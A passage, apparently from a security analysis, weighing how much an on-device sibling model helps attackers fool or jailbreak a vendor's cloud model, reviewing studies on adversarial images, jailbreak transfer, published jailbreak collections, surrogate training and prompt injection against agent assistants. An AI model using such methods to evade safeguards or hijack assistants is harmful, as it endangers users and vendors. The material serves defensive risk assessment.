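That comparison overstates the surrogate's advantage, because the query attack was designed for a different task, classifying code, and Wang's team had to adapt it. A query attack designed for search would probably need far fewer calls. But even one a hundred times more efficient would need 108 calls for each piece of code, compared with one for the surrogate.

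A sibling of Voyage-code-3 could not have increased the number of pieces that improved, because all 1,000 already had. It could only have moved them further up the ranking, and how much higher they could go depends on the test. In one test, Wang's team replaced a tenth of the irrelevant candidates for each search with disguised code, and the share of searches in which Voyage-code-3 ranked the right answer first fell from 79 to 4 per cent. In a more realistic test on three other models, they added 20 disguised pieces, one for each of 20 searches, to a shared collection of 500. The right answer often lost first place but usually stayed in the top five. An attacker who wants to push it out of the top results altogether would gain more from a better surrogate.

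A more capable surrogate does not always produce better attacks. Wang's team prepared attacks using OASIS, an open model that ranks code more accurately than CodeT5+. These attacks raised similarity scores on Voyage-code-3 by 19 points on average, compared with 27 for those prepared using CodeT5+. An attacker can try several open models with little effort to find out which works best.

### Published jailbreaks

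The least demanding alternative is to copy a jailbreak that someone else has published. Its success depends heavily on which collection the attacker picks.

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built a set of prompts that works on many models. They ran existing attack programs on four small open models and kept the 500 prompts that succeeded on the most models. These prompts succeeded an average of 82 per cent of the time on ten models not used in the preparation. Prompts chosen at random from the same pool succeeded 53 per cent of the time, so much of the gain came from simple selection.

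Older jailbreak collections did worse. Harmful requests succeeded 18 per cent of the time without a jailbreak and only 27 per cent with "Do Anything Now" prompts, a widely copied family of jailbreaks. WildJailbreaks, a larger collection, reached 63 per cent.

The new prompts also worked on a later generation of models. Zhang and colleagues used Gemma 2 in preparing the prompts, which then succeeded 97 per cent of the time on one version of Gemma 3. The main exception was a hardened version of Llama 3, where they succeeded 7 per cent of the time. The team's statement that the prompts exceeded 60 per cent on every model in a wider test evidently does not cover this version.

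The hardened model gets its resistance from circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal states when it begins to produce something harmful. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, including this one, and their reinforcement-learning attack beat it every time. A defence can therefore look strong against a fixed collection and weak against an adaptive attack, so a vendor that wants to estimate what attackers can do without its sibling has to try both.

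Zhang and colleagues also ran what amounts to a small test of siblings, in which having a relative of the target raised the success rate by at most 1.6 percentage points. To check whether their collection was biased towards the model families they had used to build it, they rebuilt it without each family in turn. Leaving out the small Gemma 2 lowered the success rate on the large Gemma 2 from 90.2 to 88.6 per cent. Leaving out two Llama models lowered it by 0.2 points on a large Llama 3.1, and from 7.0 to 5.6 per cent on the hardened Llama 3.

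An attacker had little left to gain on most of these models. The hardened Llama is more informative, because 93 per cent of the prompts failed on it even when two relatives were used to prepare them. Those relatives had not been hardened in the same way, which may be why they helped so little. The test also covers only readable prompts that existing programs wrote, and an attacker could do other things with a relative's weights.

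It is harder to establish how quickly a collection of prompts loses effectiveness once vendors patch their models. The "Do Anything Now" prompts did poorly, perhaps because vendors have trained their models against them, but the comparison does not include their success rate when they were new. To measure this properly, researchers would run the same prompts on successive versions of one cloud model.

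The effect of preparing for known attacks is clearer. Nasr and colleagues used fixed attacks as a baseline, and against some defences these succeeded only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. Adapted attacks broke the same defences almost every time. Patching against a published list can therefore make the listed attacks nearly useless while doing little to stop new ones.

An attacker can also easily update a collection of jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues designed their method so that safety testers could rerun it whenever new models or attacks appear, and an attacker can do the same. Choosing among public jailbreaks doesn't take much skill either. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) found on 15 open-weight models that a simple learning algorithm can pick effective jailbreaks from a large set without trying each one on every request.

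### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Security practitioners often argue that real attackers rarely compute gradients, because they have easier methods. Someone who wants a chatbot to break its rules can rephrase the request or copy a prompt from a forum. If nearly all attackers do this, the gradients they could get from a vendor's on-device model matter little.

For jailbreaks and prompt injection, the evidence mostly supports this view. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly. One reason is that even a small change of wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. They also point out that in ordinary computer security, too, the best attacks usually come from human ingenuity, with software as an aid.

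The argument fails for pictures, because no one can work out by hand which of thousands of pixels to change, and by how much, to make GPT-5 classify a panda as a dog. The successful attacks in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test all relied on gradients from open models. The attacker doesn't have to understand the mathematics and can run a program that someone else wrote. One of the older attacks in that test reached 96 per cent on GPT-5 and took about a minute per picture.

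Code search lies in between. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro to find the right function among several candidates, two of which they had disguised. Averaged over five programming languages, the disguised code lowered accuracy by about 18 points on GPT-5.4-mini and 17 on Gemini. Without gradients, using only words close to those in the search request, they still lowered accuracy by 11 points on both models. An attacker could do without gradients here, but would lose more than a third of the effect.

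The argument also holds only if the easier routes stay open. They depend on feedback, and an attacker gets none from a silent filter or from a stranger's AI assistant that reads his planted text once. If vendors harden their models and ban suspicious accounts quickly, attackers will have more reason to prepare attacks offline, so their current behavior is weak evidence of what they would do then.

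An attacker who needs gradients can often get them from an open model, so that need alone does not make the sibling valuable. But the sibling may still help an attacker who never computes a gradient, because he can rehearse attacks against it on his own machine, without fees, rate limits or logs that the vendor could search.

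## How much did siblings add in attacks on classifiers?

A sibling that keeps the cloud model's weights, such as a quantized copy, can make the cloud model almost trivial to fool. A sibling that the vendor trained from scratch seems to add little if the attacker can train a similar model himself. Both findings come from 2022 experiments by Hong and colleagues, who were the first to study this question. Later researchers have mostly tested related cases, such as attacks from one phone on another.

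### The experiment

Hong and colleagues tested 19 pairs of models. In each pair, a large model served as the cloud model, and a small one was either derived from it or trained to do the same job. They made the small models in six ways, including quantization, pruning, distillation and "once-for-all" training, in which a vendor trains one large network so that it can extract smaller ones from it, reusing their weights.

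The models sorted pictures from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten categories. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

The attacker could send the cloud model at most 4,000 altered versions of each picture and saw its confidence scores for each one. An attacker who also has a sibling can use its gradient as a transfer prior, a guess at which way to change the picture, and use the cloud model's scores to catch bad guesses. This attack depends less on the surrogate's quality than a pure transfer attack does, because even a mediocre surrogate can help when queries correct its mistakes.

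### Two baselines, two answers

The CIFAR-10 results show how much depends on what the attacker has without the sibling.

| Attacker's surrogate | Average queries per picture | Fooling rate | Gain over no surrogate | Gain over independent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,047 | 28% | – | – |
| Independently trained model, same architecture as the cloud model | 864 | 82% | 54 points | – |
| Distilled sibling (ResNet18, a small image network) | 752 | 85% | 57 points | 3 points |
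| Quantized sibling | 14 | 100% | 72 points | 18 points |

The distilled sibling triples the success rate of an attacker who otherwise has only queries. Compared with a model the attacker trained himself, it raises the success rate by only 3 points, a difference within the spread that Hong and colleagues report. The quantized sibling is clearly more useful to an attacker than either queries alone or a model he trained himself.

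The query averages appear to count each failed picture as 4,000 queries, so they combine how often the attack fails with how many queries it takes when it works. With no surrogate, the attack failed on 72 per cent of pictures. These failures account for 2,880 (0.72 × 4,000) of the average of 3,047 queries. The remaining 167 are spread over the 28 per cent of pictures where the attack succeeded, which gives about 600 queries per success. The same calculation gives about 175 for the independent model and 180 for the distilled sibling. When the attack worked, the distilled sibling therefore saved no queries over the independent model, which the attacker could have trained himself, and its average is lower because the attack failed slightly less often.

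With the quantized sibling, the attack averaged 14 queries per picture, so at most 14 per cent of pictures can have needed 100 or more. A larger share would by itself have pushed the average above 14. Under a tighter limit of 100 queries, the attack would therefore still succeed at least 86 per cent of the time. An attacker without a surrogate would succeed at most 28 per cent of the time under that limit, and probably much less often, because his successes took about 600 queries each.

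The independent model is a demanding baseline, though, because an attacker would need the vendor's training data and architecture to build it. Anyone can download CIFAR-10, but few outsiders have the photos or messages that a company used to train its own classifier. For an attacker without that data, the distilled sibling could add more than 3 points, but probably fewer than 57, because he can usually find some surrogate.

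An attacker can make a surrogate for the target by training a model on the target's answers. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) did this to small image classifiers of the kind that run on cheap sensors and doorbells. They sent a CIFAR-10 classifier 50,000 pictures, recorded only the labels it returned, and trained a surrogate that agreed with it on roughly five pictures in six. Attacks prepared on the surrogate cut the classifier's accuracy from 85.3 to 38 per cent.

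The 50,000 queries average 50 for each of the 1,000 pictures they attacked, and the average falls as the attacker reuses the surrogate on more pictures. That is far fewer than the 864 queries in Hong and colleagues' test, though the attack fails more often. The attacker still needs pictures like the ones the vendor used, and Huckelberry's team took theirs from the original training set. But he doesn't need the correct labels or the architecture.

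### Why inherited weights matter

Hong and colleagues found that the more closely a sibling's input gradients resemble the cloud model's, the more the sibling helps the attacker.

The reason is simple geometry. For a given picture, let *c* be the gradient of the cloud model's error and *s* the gradient of the surrogate's error. The usual measure of how well the two line up is the cosine of the angle between them:

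cos(s, c) = (s · c) / (|s| |c|)

It equals 1 if both point in exactly the same direction and 0 if following one does nothing for the other. When the attacker moves the picture a small distance ε in the direction of *s*, the cloud model's error rises by approximately:

ε × |c| × cos(s, c)

A surrogate with a cosine of 0.5 therefore gives the attacker half the effect per step of the cloud model's own gradient. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and a random direction in a space that large typically has a cosine of about 0.02, so a surrogate with a cosine of 0.2 would do about ten times better than blind guessing. This is why a model that shares no weights with the target can still save the attacker thousands of queries.

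*Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks* (2024), on attacks against radio receivers, restates an earlier theoretical result that success depends not only on gradient alignment but also on how vulnerable the target is and how erratically the surrogate's error varies. A vendor can measure the alignment before it ships anything, because it holds both models. Hong and colleagues based their proposed defence, similarity-unpairing, on the link between alignment and attack success.

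A quantized model computes nearly the same function as the original, so it's no surprise that their gradients stay close. It is less obvious why two models with the same architecture and training data should differ, but Katzir and Elovici (2021) explain much of this in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* They trained 102 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, then used two as surrogates to attack the other 100. For each surrogate, they prepared 10,000 altered pictures with matching attack settings.

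The two surrogates led to the same outcome in 80 per cent of cases when any wrong label counted as a success, and in 82 per cent when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. Much of that agreement came from cases where both failed. When Katzir and Elovici excluded the altered pictures that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27 and 14 per cent respectively. They argue that training data determines a network's behaviour only where there is enough of it, and that elsewhere the borders between categories depend largely on the network's random initialisation.

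A quantized copy keeps the effects of that random start, which a model retrained from scratch by an outsider lacks. This fits Hong and colleagues' pattern well. It also suggests caution about their smaller differences, since an independent surrogate trained from another random start might do better or worse than 82 per cent, by more than the 3 points that separate that result from the distilled sibling's.

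### How settled is the pattern?

Distillation is the least certain part, because there are many ways to do it. One setting, the temperature, controls how evenly the teacher's probabilities are spread across the possible answers before the student learns from them. If the teacher gives a picture raw scores of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, these become probabilities of 95, 5 and less than 1 per cent at temperature 1, and 38, 33 and 28 per cent at temperature 20. The higher temperature gives the student more information about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers, but makes the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones much smaller.

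Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, tested how such settings affect how useful a student is as a surrogate. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 made attacks less successful with every method they tried. Training the student partly on the correct labels usually helped the attacker. Their best student produced altered pictures that fooled the target 95 per cent of the time, about as often as those from its two larger teachers combined, and did so six times faster.

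Hong and colleagues used a temperature of 20, so their distilled sibling may have been an unusually weak surrogate. The evidence for this is indirect, because Pradhan's team attacked a third model rather than one of the teachers. The team also allowed fairly large changes to the pictures, which makes any surrogate look good. To find out, someone would have to distil one cloud model at several temperatures and attack that same model. Until then, a vendor shouldn't assume that every distilled sibling adds only 3 points.

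The result for pruning is also uncertain. For a pruned sibling on ImageNet, Hong and colleagues' main results give an average of 601 queries and a fooling rate of 88 per cent, but another table in the same paper gives 12 queries and 100 per cent. Pruning would be level with quantization at 12 queries, but much closer to retraining at 601. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora (2023) found that pruned models were about as robust as their originals to attacks prepared on the originals, which suggests that the two are closely related.

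Other evidence goes against the result for quantization. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) prepared attacks on three full-precision image classifiers and found that the attacks transferred poorly to 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models. They attribute this to misaligned gradients and to the rounding itself, which can erase a small change or magnify a larger one.

This conflicts less with Hong and colleagues than it seems to. Costa and Pinto transferred pictures from the full model to the device model, whereas an attacker on a cloud service transfers them the other way. Their pictures also had to work without correction, while Hong's attacker could use the cloud model's scores to correct a bad step. The 100 per cent figure therefore seems the better guide for an attacker who has plenty of queries, but the effect of quantization is less clear for one who gets a single attempt.

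### Two commercial services

Hong and colleagues also tried their attack on two commercial services that prepare models for devices, with nearly opposite results.

With Amazon's SageMaker Edge, the local model was functionally identical to the one on the server. Attacks succeeded about 100 per cent of the time and took fewer than 20 queries. An attacker with an identical copy effectively has white-box access to the cloud model, so this case provides little evidence about siblings that only resemble it. It does show that a commercial service can deploy the same model on both the device and the server, possibly without the customer considering the security of the server copy.

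With Google's AutoML Edge, the sibling did not help the attacker. Attacks succeeded 20 per cent of the time with the sibling, 23 per cent with no surrogate, and 29 to 35 per cent with surrogates trained independently of Google's models.

AutoML's local models may still be unsafe to publish. Hong and colleagues caution that they could only approximate the local model's gradients, and that rounding to whole numbers may have spoiled some of the small changes the attack depends on. Huckelberry and colleagues explain that a quantized network's output changes in steps. The gradient is zero on the flat part of each step and undefined at the edge, so calculating it exactly doesn't show the attacker which way to change the input.

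Later work makes this obstacle look temporary. TensorFlow Lite, a common format for models on phones, does not let users compute gradients. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) collected 244 TensorFlow Lite models from Android apps and tried to convert them into a form that allows gradients to be computed. Existing tools converted 16 of them, while the team's own program converted 92.6 per cent, or about 226. In most cases, the converted models' outputs were nearly identical to those of the originals.

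Attacks on the converted models succeeded against the models on the phones 89 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for earlier methods that relied on a similar-looking surrogate, and they changed the pictures far less. Zhou's team did not attack any cloud models, so their result doesn't show that AutoML's sibling would have done better with good gradients. The sibling may have been a poor match for the server model, for instance if Google's service trained the two separately on the same pictures. Even so, a vendor in 2026 should not rely on bad gradients for protection.

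### Attacks between phones and apps

Most related work since then has targeted models on devices. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) considers an attacker who opens up one device and uses what he learns against others that run the same application. It cites a 2022 finding that attacks prepared on one device's model easily fooled the same app's models on other devices. As with SageMaker, the models are identical, so one would expect a high success rate.

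Vendors can learn more from attacks that go through a shared ancestor. Many app developers fine-tune a public model, which leaves much of the original network in place. Huang and colleagues describe Smart App Attack, which identifies the public model behind an app's model and uses it to build a close relative of the app's model. The method succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps. The attacker gets the inherited weights from the public model, without any help from the vendor. If a vendor also fine-tuned its cloud classifier from a public model, much of what an attacker could learn from the classifier's sibling may already be public, and the sibling would add less than Hong and colleagues' baselines suggest.

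Attackers can also succeed without a model's weights. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on local models, reports a method that trained substitutes on the observed inputs and outputs of ten real apps and succeeded 66.6 per cent of the time on average. A sibling could therefore add up to 33 percentage points in such cases, but nobody measured how much one would add.

Comparing these percentages across studies is risky because definitions differ. Hong and colleagues count the share of pictures that fool the target within 4,000 queries. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the fooling rate as the share of pictures that fool the target among those that fool the surrogate. If 50 of 100 altered pictures fool the surrogate and 40 of those also fool the target, this rate is 80 per cent,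 but the attacker has fooled the target with only 40 of the 100 pictures.

How much a sibling adds also depends on the type of attack. A patch attack adds a conspicuous pattern, like a sticker, to part of a picture instead of changing every pixel slightly. In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), patches made on one small network fooled a larger network of the same family 84 per cent of the time and a network of a different design 79 per cent of the time. Quantization made little difference. If almost any surrogate works this well, a sibling can add at most 16 to 21 percentage points.

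### What carries over to present systems

The largest gains in Hong and colleagues' study came from local models that kept the cloud model's weights. The best-known vendors don't make their small language models this way. Apple's AFM 3 Core, for example, has a different design from its main server model. Vendors are more likely to run the same network on the device and in the cloud when it is already small, as many spam filters, file checkers and picture classifiers are. Although the networks in the study are old, the 14 queries and the SageMaker result are good reason for concern about those classifiers.

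A more serious limitation is that Hong's attacker saw confidence scores after every query, while many services return only a label or a decision. Without scores, searching blindly and correcting a surrogate's mistakes both become much harder, but the sibling's own gradients are unaffected. Hiding the scores would therefore lower the success rate of attackers with and without the sibling but could widen the gap between them, so it is not a substitute for examining the sibling.

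Alternatives to sibling models have also improved since 2022. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attackers combined eight open image encoders, whereas the independent baseline in the CIFAR-10 comparison used only one model. Better alternatives would probably narrow the 18-point gap in success rate, which cannot grow much because the baseline already succeeds 82 per cent of the time. The gap in queries, 14 against 864, is much further from closing.

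Katzir and Elovici argue more broadly that attackers who cannot risk failure will avoid transfer attacks, because they can't predict whether a particular altered picture will fool a model they haven't seen. For example, someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system would not accept a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Katzir and Elovici's own attack somewhat exaggerates this uncertainty, because it moves each picture only just across the surrogate's border between two labels, where small differences between models matter most.

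The objection has force against an attacker with one attempt and only a loosely related surrogate, but much less against Hong's attacker, who can fail thousands of times per picture without penalty. It also assumes that the attacker lacks the target's weights, which Katzir and Elovici call unrealistic to obtain in most real cases. A vendor that ships a functionally identical local model gives the attacker those weights, so he can check on his own device whether his picture will work.

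## How much do siblings add in attacks on language models?

A sibling probably adds little to an ordinary jailbreak, because the attacker can do almost as well without it. It could add more to prompt injection, where he gets one attempt per victim and his other tools work badly on the strongest models. Both judgements are less certain than those about classifiers, because Hong and colleagues attacked the same classifiers with and without a sibling, while the studies of language models mostly measure how well jailbreaks carry over from one model to another.

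The best-known vendors' small language models don't keep the cloud model's weights, so the question here is whether a looser resemblance also helps an attacker.

### Do similar models fall for the same jailbreaks?

The broadest evidence comes from *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), which compared 20 open models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. The models ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters, so many of the comparisons were between a phone-sized model and one that needs a server.

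Every model received the same 10,329 test prompts, which combine 313 harmful requests with 33 known types of jailbreak. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and another model scored the answers from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A prompt's strength on a model is its average score. A prompt succeeds on a model if the best of the ten answers scores at least 0.5. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores spanned the full range from 0 to 1, so someone who tries such a prompt only once can easily misjudge it.

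To measure representation similarity, the team gave the models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal state four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose states were closest. A request for a pancake recipe might have a request for a waffle recipe on its list in one model but not in another. The measure is the overlap between the two models' lists:

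similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in at least one

If two models share 44 of every 100 neighbours, their similarity is 44/156, or about 0.28. Sharing 67 gives about 0.5, and Angell and colleagues rarely saw higher values. The measure uses only the lists of neighbours, so it can compare models of different sizes. The prompts are harmless so that the result doesn't depend on how each model handles requests it should refuse.

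Twenty models form 380 ordered pairs of a source and a target. For each pair, the team used the AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The team averaged the two directions for each pair of models, so the results cover 190 distinct pairs.

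Transfer was strong between all highly similar pairs of models, but also between some dissimilar ones. A vendor whose local and cloud models are highly similar therefore has reason to worry, but a vendor can't conclude that it is safe because its models are dissimilar. Some jailbreaks may work on almost every model. If so, any source model would rank them highly, and a sibling would have no special value for finding them.

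The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. This is weak evidence about cloud models, which may be much larger.

The AUROC measures how much an attacker learns about the target by trying his prompts on something else first, not how often his attacks succeed. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 prompts work on the target and the AUROC is 0.9. On average, about 1,000 of the failures still rank above each prompt that works. An attacker with thousands of attempts would find the ranking very useful, but one with a single attempt would probably fail.

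### Manufacturing a relative with harmless questions

An attacker without a sibling may be able to make a substitute. Angell and colleagues collected a target's answers to 52,000 instructions, all harmless, and trained a model from another family to imitate those answers.

With Gemma 2 27B as the target and Qwen 2.5 14B as the imitator, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. In two other pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator after training worked better on the target than jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator before training. This held for the fixed set of prompts and for new attacks prepared on the imitator.

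This result means a vendor gains less by protecting its local model, because an attacker can produce part of the same advantage with only query access. Asking 52,000 questions at one per second takes about 14 hours. At the price per query of the GPT-5 picture attacks described earlier, it would cost around $65, though long answers would cost more. Most of the rise in similarity came early in training, so fewer questions might be enough. A content filter would not flag any of the questions, so the vendor would have to detect the attack from the volume of queries.

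But the result also suggests that distillation makes a local model more dangerous to ship. A vendor that distils its cloud model into a phone model does the same kind of training itself, probably with far more data, and then gives the resulting model to every customer. An attacker who can read the weights gets an imitation of the cloud model without querying it.

Distilling a larger model into a smaller one from the same family, such as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters into one with 3 billion, hardly changed how similar the two were. Angell and colleagues suggest that the small model's capacity sets a limit, and that small models in a family have often already been distilled from a larger one or trained on the same data. If so, a genuine sibling is already about as similar to the larger model as distillation can make it, and an attacker who has one would gain little by querying the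 cloud model to train it further.

This last finding is the weakest part of the study, because it rests on one sentence without figures. The main distillation result covers only three pairs, each trained once with the same settings. The researchers also leave mixture-of-experts models to future work, and Apple's main server model is one. Most importantly, they did not compare their imitators with a real sibling of the target. Comparing attacks on Gemma 2 27B from the trained Qwen 14B with those from Gemma 2 9B would come close to measuring how much a sibling adds to an attack.

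### Is the family name a good guide?

Two models from the same company may not be alike. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared 82 models from 24 providers, including several Gemma and Gemini models, using only the models' answers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and treated two models as neighbours if they answered the same prompts similarly.

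They then tested how well defences transfer between models. Each defence was an example of a refused request, placed before the user's prompt. The team picked the example that worked best on one model and tried it on others. A defence from the model that behaved most similarly cut the attacks' success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one from a model by the same provider. The same-provider defence did no better than one from a randomly chosen model.

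The difference is small and depends on how successes are counted. When Helm and colleagues used a language model instead of a list of refusal phrases to judge the answers, the cuts were 22.1 and 21.2 points. They also moved defences between models, not attacks, and knowing that a prompt makes two models refuse may be of little help in predicting which prompts make them comply. "Same provider" is also a coarse category, since it groups a small Gemma model with a large Gemini model regardless of how each was made.

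Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that models are similar because they share a brand. It also found that 67 of the 82 models fall into one dense cluster that spans most providers. If many chatbots behave alike, an attacker has many possible surrogates and less need for the vendor's on-device model.

In *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test more directly whether two models are related, using only harmless text. They ask one model to pick a random letter of the alphabet. They then search for a string of words that makes it pick a particular letter, such as "n", and try the same string on a second model. If the models are unrelated, the second should pick the intended letter about once in 26 attempts, or 19 times in 500.

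During the search, they penalize strings that also work on an unrelated model. What carries over is therefore mostly specific to the relatives, which makes this experiment unusually relevant to marginal value. The paper reports its results as p-values, the probability of doing at least this well by chance. Worked backwards through the paper's formula, they give the following numbers of hits in 500:

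| Model used for the search | Model tested | Search with gradients | Search without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 145 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | 37 | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 3 4B | 17 | 23 |

Llama 3.2 3B produced 37 hits, 18 more than expected by chance. The odds against getting that many by chance are several thousand to one, so the two Llama models are clearly related. But the extra hits make up less than 4 per cent of the attempts, which shows that a relationship between models can be easy to detect and still be of little use to an attacker.

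The strings found without gradients transferred better than those found with them, so it is not clear that white-box access is what makes a related model valuable. The test found no connection between two generations of small Qwen models. An on-device model can be older than the vendor's cloud model, because a phone may keep its copy after the vendor replaces the one on the server. A sibling from a previous generation may therefore reveal much less about the cloud model than its name suggests.

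The test also works when the second model returns only text, but Chen and colleagues then ask each of the 500 questions 100 times. An outsider could therefore check whether Gemma 4 is related in this sense to a current Gemini model. A positive result would show that they are related, but it would not give a success rate for jailbreaks, because picking letters is too different from answering harmful requests.

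### Optimized attacks often fail on relatives

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that attacks prepared on a small model worked poorly on its larger sibling. If shared weights or data made the two models fail in the same way, the attacks should have worked well on both. The researchers prepared the attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat using two existing methods. GCG, the gradient attack mentioned earlier, adds text that is usually gibberish, while PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the request in readable prose. The table shows how often the attacks got 520 harmful requests past other models.

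| Target | Gradient attack | Readable rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat (larger sibling) | 1.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (later generation) | 1.7% | 67.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Mixtral 7B Instruct | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 85.6% |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.1% |

Both methods did worst on the smaller Llama's closest relative. With the smaller Llama's weights, the gradient attack succeeded against that model 1.4 per cent of the time, so the weights can't have added more than 1.4 percentage points to the attack's success rate.

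The most likely explanation is that the target's safety training matters more than its base model. Vicuna 13B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, but it did not go through the safety training that Meta gave its chat models. The gradient attack succeeded on Vicuna about 66 times as often as on Llama 2 13B Chat.

Lin and colleagues argue that the added text fits the source model's weights too closely. They measured how strongly each part of an input affected a model's reading of the user's intent. In one example, the added gibberish accounted for 63 per cent of the effect on the 7-billion-parameter model but only 35 per cent on its larger sibling, which was affected more by the harmful words and refused.

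The percentages in the table overstate the harm, because the researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. They also had a model rate the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. The readable attack was counted as a success on 56 per cent of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, but the average rating was 1.52. Many of those answers must have been evasive or useless.

In the same paper, the choice of method made far more difference than the choice of surrogate, and one unrelated surrogate did better than a sibling. The paper's own method used BERT, a small open model that Google released in 2018, as the surrogate. By the lenient count, it got past Llama 2 13B Chat every time and GPT-4 98 per cent of the time. The GPT-4 figure fell to 64 per cent when GPT-4 also had to judge the answer harmful.

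Angell and colleagues trace reports of this unevenness back to two papers from 2024: *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, by Meade, Patel and Reddy, and *Failures to find transferable image jailbreaks between vision-language models*, by Schaeffer and colleagues. Later work has explained some of the failures but has not made transfer reliable.

Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attacks prepared on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen than the reverse, and describes Llama as having had stronger safety training. This is only one pair of models, but if the pattern holds generally, a phone model with light safety training would be a poor choice for preparing attacks on a cloud model with heavy safety training.

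Attacks don't always transfer, even between models that share weights. In *Snare* (2026), attacks that worked on three base models failed completely on copies of those models with a small adapter added. The adapters appear to be part of the paper's own defence, so ordinary fine-tuning may protect a model much less.

### Prompt injection leaves more room

A related model could be more useful for attacking someone else's AI assistant. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested assistants that handle simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat. They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant carried out the attacker's instruction, such as sending an email to an address the attacker chose. This is a stricter test than getting a chatbot to write something, because the assistant has to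 use the right tool with the right details.

Injections prepared on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time on other Qwen models. They succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the language model results described here, this one fits best with the idea that an attacker benefits from having a model related to the target.

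It doesn't prove the idea, because the targets also differed in how hard they were to attack. GPT-5 was hard to attack by any method. Even when Hofer and colleagues searched for injections by querying GPT-5 itself, they succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time. The other Qwen models may have been easier targets. Separating the two explanations would require attacking the same Qwen model with injections developed on a related model and with injections developed on an equally capable unrelated one.

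Success rates on GPT-5 were low, so using a sibling as the source model could in principle raise them by up to 95 points. The study doesn't show how much a small relative of GPT-5 would raise them, because its source models came from the Qwen and Gemma families.

On Qwen3-4B, the gradient attack succeeded 24.1 per cent of the time, while a search that saw only the model's responses succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to the gradient attack's instability under a reasonable computing budget. This suggests that, with current methods, an attacker with a local model might do best to ignore its gradients and use it to test attacks before trying them on the cloud model. Encrypting the weights would not prevent this if any app on the device can send prompts to the model.

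### Secret siblings and open relatives

Google's phone model has nearly identical open relatives. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) reports that the faster version of Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4 E2B and the more capable one on Gemma 4 E4B, two of the smaller open models in that family. Chou and Chang promised developers that code written for Gemma 4 would work automatically on devices with Nano 4. Google has kept secret whatever it changed when it optimized the models for phones.

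Those changes could matter to someone attacking Nano itself, but they are unlikely to help much against cloud Gemini. An attacker who wants a relative of Gemini can also use models too large for a phone, such as the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, which Helm and colleagues included among their 82 models. In the distillation experiments by Angell and colleagues, larger imitators produced attacks that transferred much better. If that applies here, the large Gemma would be a better surrogate for Gemini than any model on a Pixel.

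Extracting Nano's weights would then add almost nothing for an attacker who has Gemma. But the baseline should exclude Google's own open models, so the relevant measure is how much Gemma and Nano together help the attacker. Attackers would still have Gemma even if Nano stayed secret.

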